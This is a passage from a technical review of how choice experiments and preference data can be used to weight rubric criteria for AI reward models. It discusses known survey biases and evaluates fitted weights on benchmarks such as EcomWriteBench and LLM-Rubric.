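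The generated texts must also differ only in the features the experiment is meant to vary. A model that leaves out the side effects may also write a more cheerful summary, and people who choose that summary may be responding to its tone. GenerativeConjoint doesn't check for this automatically, so the researcher has to inspect each text. It also produces only one text per combination. If that text contains an odd phrase, everyone who sees the combination sees the phrase, so recruiting more people doesn't average out its effect. Brauner suggests generating several texts per combination and assigning them at random. Five versions of each of the eight summaries would make 40 texts, few enough for a person to read.

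A developer could run the verifier on every text to confirm that it meets only the intended criteria, and count words to keep the length at 180 or 300 words. Describing the side effects takes up space, so a complete 180-word summary has to save words elsewhere, and someone has to check that the cuts don't remove anything else people care about.

Negative controls, which are questions about something that shouldn't have changed, can help detect unintended differences between the summaries. For example, participants might rate how friendly each summary sounds. If they rate the summaries that include side effects as less friendly, the part-worth for side effects includes some reaction to the tone. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) uses such questions in experiments with simulated users of a book and film recommender, including some about demographic traits that a conversation with the recommender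 shouldn't alter.

### Choice experiments on AI products

Researchers have used choice experiments to study what people want from AI, but mainly to compare products or principles. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each respondent made six choices between two subscription plans, and could choose neither. The plans varied in monthly price and in whether humans reviewed conversations, whether the company trained models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

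Zou fitted a logit model to users' choices between plans and divided each feature's coefficient by the coefficient for price. This expresses each trade-off in dollars and cancels out the noise in people's choices. Users would pay $11.20 a month to avoid human review, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. These amounts imply that users value avoiding sponsored answers more than twice as much as keeping their conversations out of training, but when Zou asked for the main reason behind each choice, they named the two equally often, at 16% each.

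In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia about 11 ethical principles. Each person made 11 choices between two AI systems for medical, financial or educational use. Each system had four of the principles, so people never had to compare all 11 at once. This approach would also suit long rubrics. With solidarity as the baseline at zero, the coefficients were highest for privacy (0.23), justice and fairness (0.18) and transparency (0.16). Sustainability did not differ significantly from solidarity.

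With 9,119 choices, Carroll and colleagues could estimate these averages precisely, with standard errors of about 0.02. But the model barely predicted individual choices. Its log-likelihood corresponds to a typical probability of 0.509 for the chosen option, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. One reason is that people differed. The largest of the four groups the researchers identified, with 47% of participants, had no clear preference for any principle except responsibility.

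Neither experiment measured how much a user cares about a requirement in a particular request. Choosing a system "designed to be fair in operation" doesn't show what a person would want left out of a drug-trial summary. Zou's experiment comes closer in one respect, because each choice concerned a task the person used AI for. People valued avoiding human review at $9.45 a month for tasks they did not consider sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones, while they valued avoiding sponsored answers about the same regardless of sensitivity.

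## Known biases of choice experiments and their remedies

The drug-trial experiment gave exact part-worths because its imaginary respondents noticed every difference between the summaries and always chose the one they preferred. Real respondents skip information, get tired and choose carelessly when nothing depends on the answer. The researcher's choice of levels also affects what respondents seem to care about. Some of these biases change the ratios between part-worths, while others only make all the part-worths larger or smaller by the same factor. A reward depends on the ratios. Halving every weight leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, and GRPO computes the same advantages because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

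### The range of the levels

An attribute seems more important when the options differ more on it. *The effect of differences in the number of attribute levels on conjoint results* (Wittink, Krishnamurthi and Reibstein, 1990) describes this effect as well known. Much of the increase in importance is correct, as with the earlier swing questions about summaries of 300 and 900 words. If every extra word bothers the woman equally, replacing the 300-word summaries in the drug-trial experiment with 900-word ones raises length's share from 10% to 40%.

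The bias arises because people tend to spread their impressions evenly over whatever levels they see. The longest summary in the survey may then feel very long, whether it has 300 words or 900. If so, a survey with a narrow range overstates how much each extra word bothers users, and a survey with a wide range understates it. Switching to another measure doesn't solve the problem, because the range also affects regression coefficients, comparisons of pairs and people's own ratings of importance.

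The best remedy for the range effect is to show failures as large as those the model produces. If summaries that break the word limit typically run to 300 words, the survey should compare a 180-word summary that meets the limit with a 300-word one. The weight then reflects the failure users would see, although people may still judge a length by its place in the range. The range effect also applies to requirements scored only as met or unmet, because the researcher still has to decide how badly the failing summary fails, and exaggerating the failure gives the requirement too much weight.

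### The number of levels

In conjoint studies, adding levels between an attribute's best and worst often changes its measured importance, though it shouldn't, because the range stays the same. One cause is the arithmetic of rankings. Suppose a man cares only about whether a summary gets the dose right, and breaks ties by choosing the shorter summary. He ranks four summaries, which have a right or wrong dose and 180 or 300 words, and the researcher gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Summaries with the right dose average 3.5 points and those with the wrong dose 1.5, a range of 2. Short summaries average 3 points and long ones 2, a range of 1, so length gets a third of the importance. If the researcher adds summaries of 220 and 260 words, there are eight summaries, scored from 8 down to 1. The dose now has a range of 4 and length a range of 3, which raises length's share to 43%.

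Wittink, Krishnamurthi and Nutter (1982), in *Comparing Derived Importance Weights Across Attributes*, consider this explanation and two others. Researchers may define more levels for attributes they already consider critical, or respondents may pay more attention to an attribute with more levels. When MBA students ranked hypothetical summer jobs, a mathematical adjustment removed much of the effect. But Wittink, Krishnamurthi and Reibstein found an equally strong effect when people rated the options instead of ranking them, so the arithmetic of rankings is probably not the whole cause.

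The number-of-levels effect can be large. *Number of Levels Effect in CBC* (Orme and Hewett, 2023) describes a 1991 study of refrigerators in which going from two levels to four more than doubled the importance of energy cost. Adding two intermediate levels has also raised an attribute's importance about as much as tripling its range.

De Wilde, Cooke and Janiszewski (2008), in *Attentional Contrast During Sequential Judgments*, trace part of the effect to novelty. If one attribute has four levels and another has two, each of the four levels appears in two of the eight possible combinations, and each of the two levels appears in four. People attend more to the attribute whose levels they have seen less often. In three experiments, people stated the most they would pay for each option. The effect appeared when one attribute had more levels than the other. When the numbers were equal, it appeared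 only if the researchers showed some levels less often. They could also reverse the effect.

Orme and Hewett tested whether the effect persists when people choose between options. They varied the number of levels of one attribute while keeping its range fixed. The price of a television ranged from $500 to $1,000, and the driving range of an electric car from 150 to 450 miles. Each person made eight choices, each time picking one of three products or none.

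| Number of levels | Importance of television price | Importance of driving range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 49% |
| 3 | 25% | 51% |
| 4 | 35% | 50% |
| 11 | 43% | 57% |
| 21 | 38% | 56% |

Adding two price levels in the television survey raised the importance of price by seven points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The importance of driving range did not rise until it had more than four levels. Importance did not rise between 11 and 21 levels in either survey, and the effects were far smaller than in the older studies that used ratings.

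The simplest remedy for the number-of-levels effect is to give every attribute the same number of levels and show each level equally often. An experiment in which every requirement is either met or unmet does this automatically. But if a survey describes length at five levels and the other requirements at two, length may get too much weight.

### Choices without consequences

The woman might pick the summary that lists every side effect because that seems responsible, then give her father the shorter one. This would be an example of hypothetical bias, economists' term for the difference between choices in a survey and choices in a more realistic setting. They have mostly measured it in money. Across 115 comparisons for private goods, people said they would pay about 21% more on average than they really paid. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues,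 2021) reports that other reviews have put the overstatement as high as a factor of three. The reviews disagree about whether choice questions produce less bias than asking for an amount directly.

For estimating weights, an error in the total people say they would pay matters less than an error in their trade-offs. Haghani and colleagues reviewed 57 articles that compared hypothetical choices with more realistic ones. The bias was often negligible in health research and significant in consumer and transport research, with mixed results in environmental research. Many studies found that people overstated the total they would pay or how often they would buy anything, but that their trade-offs between attributes were about right once the analysis allowed for different amounts of noise in the two kinds of choice. This is encouraging for a developer, who needs to know how many extra words a list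 of side effects is worth to the woman, not whether she would pay for the summary.

Haghani and colleagues describe experiments by Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter in which people overstated what they would give up for a wildlife campaign but not for a restaurant voucher. The proposed explanation is that people like to see themselves as good. Some requirements in a request also have a moral side. Listing every side effect in a summary sounds more responsible than keeping the summary short, so a hypothetical survey may overstate how much users care about side effects relative to length.

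Holding people to their choices can improve predictions considerably. Ding, Grewal and Liechty (2005), in *Incentive-aligned conjoint analysis*, ran an experiment in a Chinese restaurant where some diners made hypothetical choices between dinner specials and others were held to what they chose. On a measure based on the top two choices, part-worths from the binding choices predicted new choices correctly 59% of the time, compared with 26% for the hypothetical ones. In a second study, with snacks, the figures were 36% and 16%. Diners who made binding choices were also more sensitive to price, so the trade-offs themselves had changed. Later experiments suggest that adaptive questions with hypothetical choices can predict about as well as ordinary questions with binding ones, and that adaptive questions with binding choices predict best.

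Cheaper remedies have a less consistent record. In the second part of their review, Haghani and colleagues examine 56 tests of them:

- A "cheap talk" script warns people about the bias and asks them to choose as they would in real life. It usually lowers the amounts people say they would pay. When researchers could check against more realistic choices, the results were mixed. In one field test with apples, most of the reductions were not statistically significant.
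- Certainty questions ask how sure people are of each choice. Unsure people choose more randomly, which helps an analyst to allow for noise, but a poor method of correcting for uncertainty can make the bias worse.
- Honesty priming has people unscramble sentences containing words such as "sincere" before they choose. It removed the bias in one food study and had no detectable effect in a study of environmental policy.

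Haghani and colleagues still recommend at least one such remedy in every study. Because generating a response costs little, a developer can do better by letting users make choices about their own requests and giving them the response they pick. This makes the choice real for requirements such as length and plain language. The choice about the dose has to remain hypothetical or use harmless errors, since nobody should give the woman a summary with a dangerous error.

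### Requirements that people ignore

Comparing two summaries on four requirements takes effort, so some people ignore one or more of the requirements. Researchers call this attribute non-attendance. Someone who ignores the dose chooses like someone who doesn't care about it, so the estimated part-worth for the dose falls towards zero.

Respondents in choice experiments often ignore some of the attributes, which is called non-attendance. *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research* (Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead, 2026) cites a review of 32 articles in which, on average, only 47% of respondents attended to every attribute. It also found that reports of three-quarters of 70 recent choice experiments in environmental economics did not mention the problem.

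The effect on the weights depends on what people ignore. Using the part-worths from the drug-trial example, with 2.0 for the dose, 0.8 each for side effects and jargon, and 0.4 for length, the same four questions would give these results:

| | Dose | Side effects | No jargon | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone attends to everything | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| A quarter choose at random | 1.40 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
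| Half ignore only the dose | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Random choices shrink all the part-worths but barely change their shares. The dose still makes up 50% of the total, and length rises from 10% to 11%. But if half the people ignore the dose, its share falls to 33%, and jargon and length together outweigh it. A reward with these weights would score Response B, which has the wrong dose, above Response A.

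A researcher can detect non-attendance by asking people what they ignored, or by inferring it from their choices with a latent class model, which assumes that the sample contains several kinds of people but doesn't know who belongs to which. In the simplest version, one class attends to everything and the other to nothing. The likelihood of person i's choices is

Lᵢ = π ∏ Pᵢₜ + (1 − π)(1/J)ᵀ

where π is the share of people in the attending class, Pᵢₜ is the logit probability of the person's choice in question t, J is the number of options per question and T is the number of questions. People in the other class pick each option with probability 1/J. The computer looks for the part-worths and the value of π that make everyone's choices most probable. A fuller model has a class for every combination of ignored attributes. That means 16 classes for four requirements and more than a million for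 twenty, so researchers have to leave most of them out.

Hindsley and colleagues fitted the simple version to two surveys. In the first, 906 people chose between plans for restoring an estuary in Florida, and the model put 24% of them in the non-attending class. Allowing for this class made the coefficient for tax 50% larger and those for the other attributes 20% to 28% larger. The estimated amount people would pay for an attribute is its coefficient divided by the tax coefficient, so these amounts fell by 15% to 20%. In the second survey, 485 anglers chose between charter fishing trips, and 45% fell into the non-attending class. The correction raised the estimated value of some trip features by up to 38% and lowered that of others by 20% or more. Real surveys can show larger changes in ratios than the random choices in the table, and the direction is hard to predict.

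The problem gets worse if researchers measure value in units of the ignored attribute. Koetse, in *Effects of payment vehicle non-attendance in choice experiments on value estimates*, shows that people who ignore cost lower its estimated coefficient, which makes the other attributes look worth more money. The same would happen if a developer measured the value of each requirement by how many extra words users would accept to have it met, and many users ignored length.

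But *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in Choice Experiments* reports that some people ignore an attribute because they don't care about it. Their zero is accurate, and excluding it from the average would overstate how much users care. The remedy is to ask people whether they ignored a requirement and, if so, why. Someone who didn't notice the wrong dose needs a clearer question, but if someone ignored jargon because they don't care about it, their answer is already useful.

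Eye tracking gives a more direct record of what people look at. *Influence of non-attendance on choices with varying complexity* (2018) combined it with choice experiments on 109 and 117 people and found that participants ignored attributes. A developer can also make the task easier. Sawtooth Software's *Number of Attributes/Levels/Tasks in CBC* suggests showing only a few attributes in each question, or using an adaptive survey that drops those a person considers entirely unimportant. With fewer requirements to compare at once, people should ignore fewer of them, but this can't make a hidden error visible.

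### Requirements that people refuse to trade

The opposite problem arises when someone rejects every summary with the wrong dose, however good the rest is. This violates the standard theory's assumption that people weigh all the information, which Healthcare Economist's *What is attribute non-attendance?* (2014) explains. If everyone did this, the estimated part-worth of the wrong dose would grow without limit.

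In a pooled sample, the logit model still produces a finite part-worth for the dose. Suppose 30% of people always reject the wrong dose and the rest have the usual part-worths. Fitting the model to everyone's answers to the four questions would then give part-worths of 2.34 for the dose, 0.70 each for side effects and jargon, and 0.33 for length. The dose's share rises from 50% to 58%, which describes neither group correctly. A summary with the wrong dose can still receive 42% of the reward, although 30% of people would reject it and the others would give it half.

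A researcher can look for such a rule in how each person chooses when the dose conflicts with several other requirements. Someone with the usual part-worths prefers the right dose to plain language and brevity together 69% of the time, and so has about a 2% chance of choosing it in all of ten such questions. A person who chooses it all ten times either refuses to trade the dose away or values it much more than average. Asking directly which failures would make the summary unusable can help distinguish the two. A requirement that people refuse to trade away should become a condition for accepting the response, because even a very large weight only approximates that rule.

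### Inconsistent respondents

As the example of tired respondents showed, noisy choices make people appear to care less about everything. This happens because the logit model can estimate only the products μβₖ, where βₖ is the part-worth of requirement k and μ measures how consistently people choose, so a lower μ shrinks every estimate. Inconsistent answering is a serious problem in online surveys. To check for it, Orme and Hewett asked six questions before their main ones, each asking for the best and worst of three items, with each item appearing in three questions. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 59% of respondents failed the check, and their answers were hardly distinguishable from random ones. On a commercial panel, 21% failed.

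A comparison of two groups' trade-offs has to allow for differences in μ, and a test that Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed in 1993 does so. The researcher fits the model to each group separately, then fits a joint model with one set of part-worths and a single number that scales them up or down for one group. With four requirements, the separate models have eight parameters in total and the joint model has five. If the groups make the same trade-offs, twice the difference in log-likelihood should follow a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A value above 7.8 is evidence at the 5% level that their trade-offs differ.

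When users disagree, differences in how consistently they choose can also distort their average weights. Suppose half the users value the right dose at 2 and brevity at 1, and the other half do the reverse. If everyone chooses equally consistently, a summary with only the right dose and one with only the right length each get 50% of the votes. If the second group's choices are twice as noisy, the summary with the right dose gets 55%. The pooled weights then favour the people who answer most consistently, who may be experts or just people with more time. Estimating a separate μ for each group reduces this problem, but only if the researcher knows which groups differ.

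### Requirements left out of the experiment

People may also care about something the researcher didn't include. If it varies independently of the four requirements, leaving it out adds noise and shrinks all four part-worths by roughly the same factor. If it varies with one of the requirements, that requirement's part-worth will include its effect, as in the earlier example of tone and side effects.

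In a linear regression with two requirements, leaving out the second gives the first a coefficient of

β₁ + β₂δ

where δ is how much more often responses that meet the first requirement also meet the second. A logit model behaves in roughly the same way. Suppose a developer analyses ordinary responses but forgets to include length, and responses that list every side effect meet the word limit 50 percentage points less often than the rest. The part-worth for side effects then comes out as about 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.6, because it includes the cost of the extra words.

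Measuring length removes that error, but the estimates are still less precise if length is strongly correlated with another attribute. With two attributes, the variance of each estimate grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between them. At r = 0.9, the developer needs about five times as many choices for the same precision. A designed experiment avoids both problems for the attributes it varies independently, but people may still infer things they weren't told, such as that a long summary was written with care. Giving them the relevant facts makes this less likely.

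Including every possible requirement also causes problems, because people then have more to ignore. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) describes a test that developers could copy. The test varies the number of attributes describing political candidates, for instance between two, four and six, and checks whether an attribute's rank in importance, or even the direction of its effect, changes. It also checks whether the difference between close levels matters, by comparing candidates with adjacent ages on the list, such as 40 and 52. If the weight people gave the dose relative to jargon changed a lot between a short survey and a long one, developers couldn't safely use either result in a reward.

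### Order, fatigue and the other options

People sometimes favour the option on the left or the attribute at the top of a table. If the attribute "right dose" always appears at the top, its part-worth may partly reflect its position. Randomising the order removes the systematic part of this error, and a constant in the model can account for a preference for the left-hand option. If 60% of people pick the left of two equally good summaries, the constant is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

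Fatigue makes later choices noisier and may also lead people to ignore some requirements. Question order can also matter because people often make their first choices somewhat arbitrarily and then try to stay consistent with them, so a clear pattern in the answers doesn't guarantee a stable preference. A developer should randomise the order of the questions and compare the ratios between part-worths from early and late choices. If all the part-worths shrink by a third in the second half, that suggests extra noise, but if only the part-worth for the dose falls, that suggests people stopped checking the dose. Remedies can also wear off during the survey, as honesty priming did in an experiment described in the second part of the review by Haghani and colleagues.

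With more than two options, the logit model also assumes that the ratio of the probabilities of choosing A and B doesn't depend on the other options. This assumption, called independence from irrelevant alternatives, fails when some options are near-copies of each other. In the drug-trial example, 69% of people choose A over B. If the researcher adds a copy of B with slightly different wording, the model predicts that A's share will fall to 53%. But most people who preferred A will probably still choose it, while the other 31% split between the two versions of B. A model fitted to those choices would put the difference in value between A and B at 1.5 instead of 0.8.

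Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed in 1982 that adding an option clearly worse than B, but not clearly worse than A, can make more people choose B. Models that give each option a fixed value cannot explain this. *Choice experiments in non-market value analysis* (Koemle and Yu, 2020) discusses an alternative model in which people try to minimise regret, so an option's appeal depends on what they would give up by choosing it.

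Showing two responses at a time avoids most of these problems, because there is no third option to affect the choice. But weights estimated from pairs may overrate or underrate a requirement when users choose from a longer list. If users normally see several responses together, some of the test questions should show several too.

### Ratios and overall size

A bias that scales all part-worths by the same factor cancels out when the developer divides the weights by their total. Noise in one person's answers is the clearest example. Fatigue is another, as long as it only makes people less consistent. Random respondents and omitted requirements that vary independently have nearly the same effect. All of these problems still reduce precision, so the developer needs more choices to get reliable ratios.

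Most of the other biases change the ratios, including selective inattention, refusals to trade, correlated omissions and effects of the other options. Range and number-of-levels effects change them when they favour some attributes over others, and unequal consistency changes them only when the researcher pools people who have different priorities. Hypothetical bias often leaves the ratios intact, but the diners in the restaurant experiment became more sensitive to price when their choices were real, and people overstate the value of things that make them feel virtuous. Collecting more answers doesn't correct any of these errors. In the drug-trial survey, for example, checking that the first hundred respondents had noticed the wrong dose would be more useful than adding a thousand more.

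## Tests of weights fitted to human preferences

Weights inferred from choices are worth fitting only if they predict new choices better than weights that take less work to obtain. They predict better than equal weights, especially for kinds of request that the fitting data covered. It is unknown whether they also predict better than judge-assigned weights, because nobody seems to have compared the two on the same criteria.

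Most of the studies also don't use a designed experiment. Researchers take existing model responses, ask people which of two they prefer, and fit weights to the answers. This takes less work than writing texts to specification, but it makes the weights harder to trust.

### EcomWriteBench

The most detailed test comes from Liang and colleagues, whose benchmark contains 3,861 queries from 69 writing tasks in online retail. A task is a kind of request with its own instructions, such as replying to a customer or recommending a meal for delivery. Language models extracted 37 "abilities" from the instructions, and people helped revise the list. Abilities are criteria general enough to reuse across tasks, such as valid formatting, claims supported by the input, and empathy. About 15 of them apply to the average task. Simple programs check a few abilities. For each of the others, three language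 models score the response from 0 to 10, and the ability score is the average of the three.

People who work in retail compared pairs of responses to the same query. The main analysis uses the 18,780 pairs on which all the annotators agreed. For each pair, let Δ list how far the preferred response outscored the other on each ability. The fitted weights w minimise

Σ max(0, 1 − w·Δ)²

and none of them may be negative. This is a margin loss, which penalises a pair unless the preferred response leads by at least 1. Take the part-worths from the drug-trial example, 2.0 for the dose, 0.8 each for side effects and jargon, and 0.4 for length. If the woman prefers Response A, its lead is 2.0 − 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.8, which falls 0.2 short of the margin, so the pair adds 0.04 to the loss. If she prefers Response B, the pair adds 1.8², or 3.24. Pairs with a lead above 1 add nothing, so the fit concentrates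 on pairs that the weights get wrong or barely right.

Each task has only about 218 pairs for fitting, which is not many for 15 weights. Liang and colleagues therefore fit the weights in three steps. Global weights come from all the tasks together, category weights from the tasks in each of 13 categories, and task weights from a single task. The task weights minimise

Σ max(0, 1 − w·Δ)² + μ‖w − w_c‖²

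where w_c stands for the category's weights. The second term penalises distance from them. A very large μ keeps every task at its category's weights, while μ = 0 lets each task go its own way. A similar penalty can tie the category weights to the global ones. Finally, the researchers rescale each task's weights to add up to 1.

Each task's queries were divided into five groups, and weights fitted on four were used to predict preferences in the fifth. In a second test, whole tasks were left out, and preferences for them were predicted from other tasks in the same category. This test covers 68 of the 69 tasks because one was alone in its category. The table gives pairwise agreement in percent.

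| | New queries, known tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score per response | 78.5 | |
| Uniform weights | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| Global weights | 85.2 | 84.6 |
| Category weights | 87.1 | 84.8 |
| Task weights | 89.0 | |

Uniform and task weights use the same ability scores, so the weights alone account for the gain of 6.4 percentage points. On unseen tasks, global weights gain only 2.05 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.16 to 2.95. Category weights show no statistically significant improvement over global weights on those tasks. So most of the benefit depends on having preferences about the same kind of request.

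### How far to trust the gain

Unanimous pairs are probably the easy ones. Liang and colleagues also tested the weights on 39,321 pairs that required only a majority. Agreement fell to 72.7% for uniform weights and 77.3% for task weights, so the gain from task weights shrank from 6.4 points to 4.6. That is still a clear gain, but even the task weights failed to match nearly a quarter of these preferences.

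The annotators were retail practitioners, not the people the texts were meant to serve. A practitioner may care that a reply promises no unauthorised refund, while the customer just wants to know when the parcel will arrive. A developer who wants to know what requesters care about would have to ask them.

The researchers also chose the penalties by trying 64 combinations on the same held-out groups they used to measure the reported agreement. This makes the 89.0% optimistic, but probably only slightly. Fitting each task on its own, with no penalty to tune at that level, gives about 88.6%. The global weights have no penalty to choose, so the result on unseen tasks doesn't have this problem.

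The rule that counts ties as errors may matter more. It lowers agreement under uniform weights, so some of the gain from fitting weights may come from breaking ties rather than from better priorities. Averaging three judges also breaks ties, and it raised agreement under uniform weights from 75.5% with the best single judge to 82.5%. That gain is about as large as the one from fitting weights, and averaging needs no preference data.

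The biggest gap is that the fitted weights are not compared with judge-assigned weights. In the "one overall score" row, each judge model rates the whole response, weighing the considerations implicitly rather than setting weights on the 37 abilities. The difference between 78.5% and 89.0% therefore reflects both the weights and the separate scoring of abilities, and separate scoring with uniform weights already gains 4 of those 10 points. The judge-assigned weights of Yang and colleagues gained 2.6 points over uniform ones on other benchmarks, which is about what global weights gain here on unseen tasks. The data and the treatment of ties differ too much to say which method is better, but the two look close for a new kind of request.

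### When ordinary responses cannot identify the weights

Good predictions don't guarantee good weights, because features of ordinary responses often come in bundles. Suppose every summary that a model writes either lists the side effects and runs past 200 words, or leaves them out and stays under the limit. Whenever two summaries differ on side effects, they also differ on length, in the opposite direction. People's choices then reveal how much more they value the side effects than brevity, S − L, but not what either is worth. All three sets of part-worths below fit such choices equally well, since S − L is 0.4 in each:

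| Dose | Side effects | No jargon | Length | Predicted share choosing A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 69% |
| 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 77% |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 40% |

The top row contains the true values. The rows differ on A and B because Response B lists all the side effects in under 200 words, and the data contain nothing like it. Collecting more choices of the same kind doesn't help. Neither does a held-out test, because the held-out summaries have the same bundle, so all three rows get the same pairwise agreement.

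Training can reveal the difference. If the model learns to write summaries that are both short and complete, the reward scores a combination that nobody judged, and the score depends on which row the fitting procedure happened to pick. A procedure that prefers the smallest non-negative weights would pick the middle row and give brevity no value. Pulling the weights towards those from other tasks is more sensible, provided that one feature can vary without the other in those tasks. In a designed experiment, the researcher writes summaries with the missing combinations.

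Real bundles are usually looser than this one, so the weights are imprecise rather than impossible to determine. In Liang and colleagues' data, no ability was an exact combination of the others across all tasks together, but the responses varied less within single tasks. They counted the pairs of responses that differed by more than half a point on each ability in each task. The median was 65 pairs, but 81 of the 1,069 combinations of ability and task had none.

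They also refitted the category weights on 300 random resamples of the queries. For personalised product feeds, the share of weight on structure and format stayed between 32% and 45%. The share on style ranged from 13% to 64% for reminders to buy something again, and from 0% to 73% for user reviews. A developer could use the structure and format weight for product feeds as a rough measure of priorities, but not the style weight for user reviews.

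Liang and colleagues attribute the high weight on style in reviews and reminders to a lack of variety in content. The query mostly fixes what each response has to cover, so the responses differ mainly in how natural their phrasing is. On this explanation, the weight reflects how the responses differ rather than what people want, since readers might care a great deal about content but have had no chance to show it.

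A related weakness is that the validation holds out queries but not any of the seven model configurations being compared. If people like one model for reasons outside the list of abilities, the fit can give weight to the abilities that model is good at, and those weights will still predict preferences on new queries answered by the same models. Including a constant for each model partly fixes this, as *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) does when it estimates tastes for features such as links and length. The constants account for a model's general appeal, but not for the appeal of features that tend to occur together within its responses. If the weights will be used as a reward, the more relevant test would hold out the model that the developer intends to train.

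### LLM-Rubric and other fitted methods

The earlier method in *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network. A language model answers nine multiple-choice questions about a conversation, on matters such as citations, conciseness and overall satisfaction. The network uses the probabilities the model gives to each answer to predict how satisfied a particular human judge would be, on a scale from 1 to 4. For training, 24 professional annotators supplied 741 ratings of 250 simulated conversations about a cloud computing service.

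On 223 real conversations, the network's typical error was 0.42 points. The language model's direct rating of satisfaction was off by 0.90, worse than always predicting the average (0.82). But the network's predictions correlated at only 0.35 with the ratings. When the researchers gave it the annotators' answers to the eight detailed questions, the correlation rose to 0.72. The language model's wrong answers were therefore a larger problem than how the network combined them.

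Scoring errors affect what fitted weights mean. The language model's ratings of conciseness had a correlation of just 0.06 with the annotators' ratings. No fitting procedure can recover how much people value conciseness from such scores, and a weighted sum fitted to them would give it little weight even if people cared about it a lot. Smaller errors have a similar but smaller effect. If half of all responses meet a criterion and the verifier gets a random 20% of verdicts wrong, a linear regression estimates the criterion's weight at 60% of its true value. The lower weight improves predictions, but it is lower because of the verifier's mistakes, not because users care less about the criterion.

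Liang and colleagues adapted LLM-Rubric to their retail data, using a newer language model and nine questions written for each task. This version reached 86.3%, compared with 89.0% for their own weighted sum. LLM-Rubric's network reached 86.9% when given the same ability scores as the weighted sum. Several other ways of combining those scores, including linear regression and random forests, reached between 86% and 87%. So a plain sum with non-negative weights did at least as well as more flexible models, and its weights can be read directly.

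The choice of criteria made a bigger difference. Two other recent methods, MetaMetrics and AutoMetrics, build their own measures of quality and then fit a combination of them to human preferences. They reached 75.6% and 74.1%, well below equal weights on the 37 abilities. These results support Dawes's advice from the 1970s to put the effort into choosing what to measure.

Results elsewhere are mixed:

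- Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, recovered the weights behind the grading of 1,240 chemistry answers on 27 criteria by regressing total scores on the verdicts. The weights came out close to whole numbers, and for three of the four exam questions they explained at least 98.5% of the variation in scores. This shows that regression works when people really do add up points, as graders do. Users choosing between two summaries probably don't.
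- *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) combined scores from 10 specialised judge models on 2,000 samples, and learned combinations beat fixed rules such as the average. The samples come from a dataset that GPT-4 originally scored, so the result may not carry over to people.
- *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) found learned weights ahead of equal ones in nine of ten settings, but warns that they need labelled data and can overfit.
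- *PRISM* (2026), which is unrelated to the survey dataset of the same name, tested a method that combines criterion ratings with a random forest. On four tasks, a judge model that simply rated the whole response did better.

Some developers train a language model to write the weights. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model reads a conversation with someone who needs support and writes a weighted rubric. It earns a reward when the rubric scores the response people preferred above the other one, and a further reward when the largest weight goes to the kind of support that appears most often in the preferred response. The second reward is questionable because the most frequent kind of support may not be the reason people preferred the response.

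Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, went further and used the learned rubrics to train research agents. They collected over 5,000 research questions, each with two reports. Sixteen experts judged the pairs, at least three per pair. The researchers then trained a model to write a weighted rubric for each question, with a reward of +1 if the rubric ranked the preferred report higher and −1 if it didn't, plus smaller rewards for format and quality. Research agents trained on these rubrics improved substantially on a benchmark of 100 questions. But the model learned criteria and weights together, so the improvement can't be attributed to the weights.

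### Sharing weights across requests

The woman may be the only person who ever asks for this summary, so a developer has to fit weights for a kind of request, such as "summarise a medical document for a lay reader". Liang and colleagues measured how much data this takes by repeating their analysis with fewer queries. Uniform weights, which require no preference data, reach 82.5% agreement.

| Unanimous pairs per task | Global weights | Task weights, fitted separately | Task weights, shared |
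|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 84.0 |
| 21 | 84.5 | 80.4 | 85.4 |
| 52 | 85.1 | 84.0 | 86.6 |
| 105 | 85.1 | 86.0 | 87.3 |
| About 218 | 85.2 | 88.6 | 89.0 |

With 11 or 21 pairs, weights fitted separately to each task do worse than equal weights, as the older literature on prediction would suggest. They overtake equal weights somewhere between 21 and 52 pairs, or roughly one to three pairs per ability, which is far fewer than the 15 or 20 observations per predictor that Dawes recommended. The ban on negative weights probably helps because it fixes every sign in advance. Unanimous pairs also contain less noise than most data on human judgment.

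Sharing weights across tasks helps most when data are scarce, adding 5.6 points with 11 pairs per task but only 0.4 with all the pairs. Global weights stop improving at around 52 pairs per task, because no single set of weights suits every task. A developer with a small budget should spread the comparisons over many kinds of request and share the weights, then collect more for the kinds that occur most often. The true cost is higher than the table shows, because fewer than half of the pairs with a clear majority were unanimous.

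Different rubrics also need criteria in common to share weights. "The summary gives the same dose as the trial report" applies to one request, but it is a case of the general criterion "the response agrees with its source". A developer could fit a weight for the general criterion and apply it to the dose, but the rubric would then treat a wrong dose like any other mismatch with the source, such as a misspelt name. Someone would still have to adjust the weight for how serious the particular error is, which is the kind of judgment that language models and experts make from the request.

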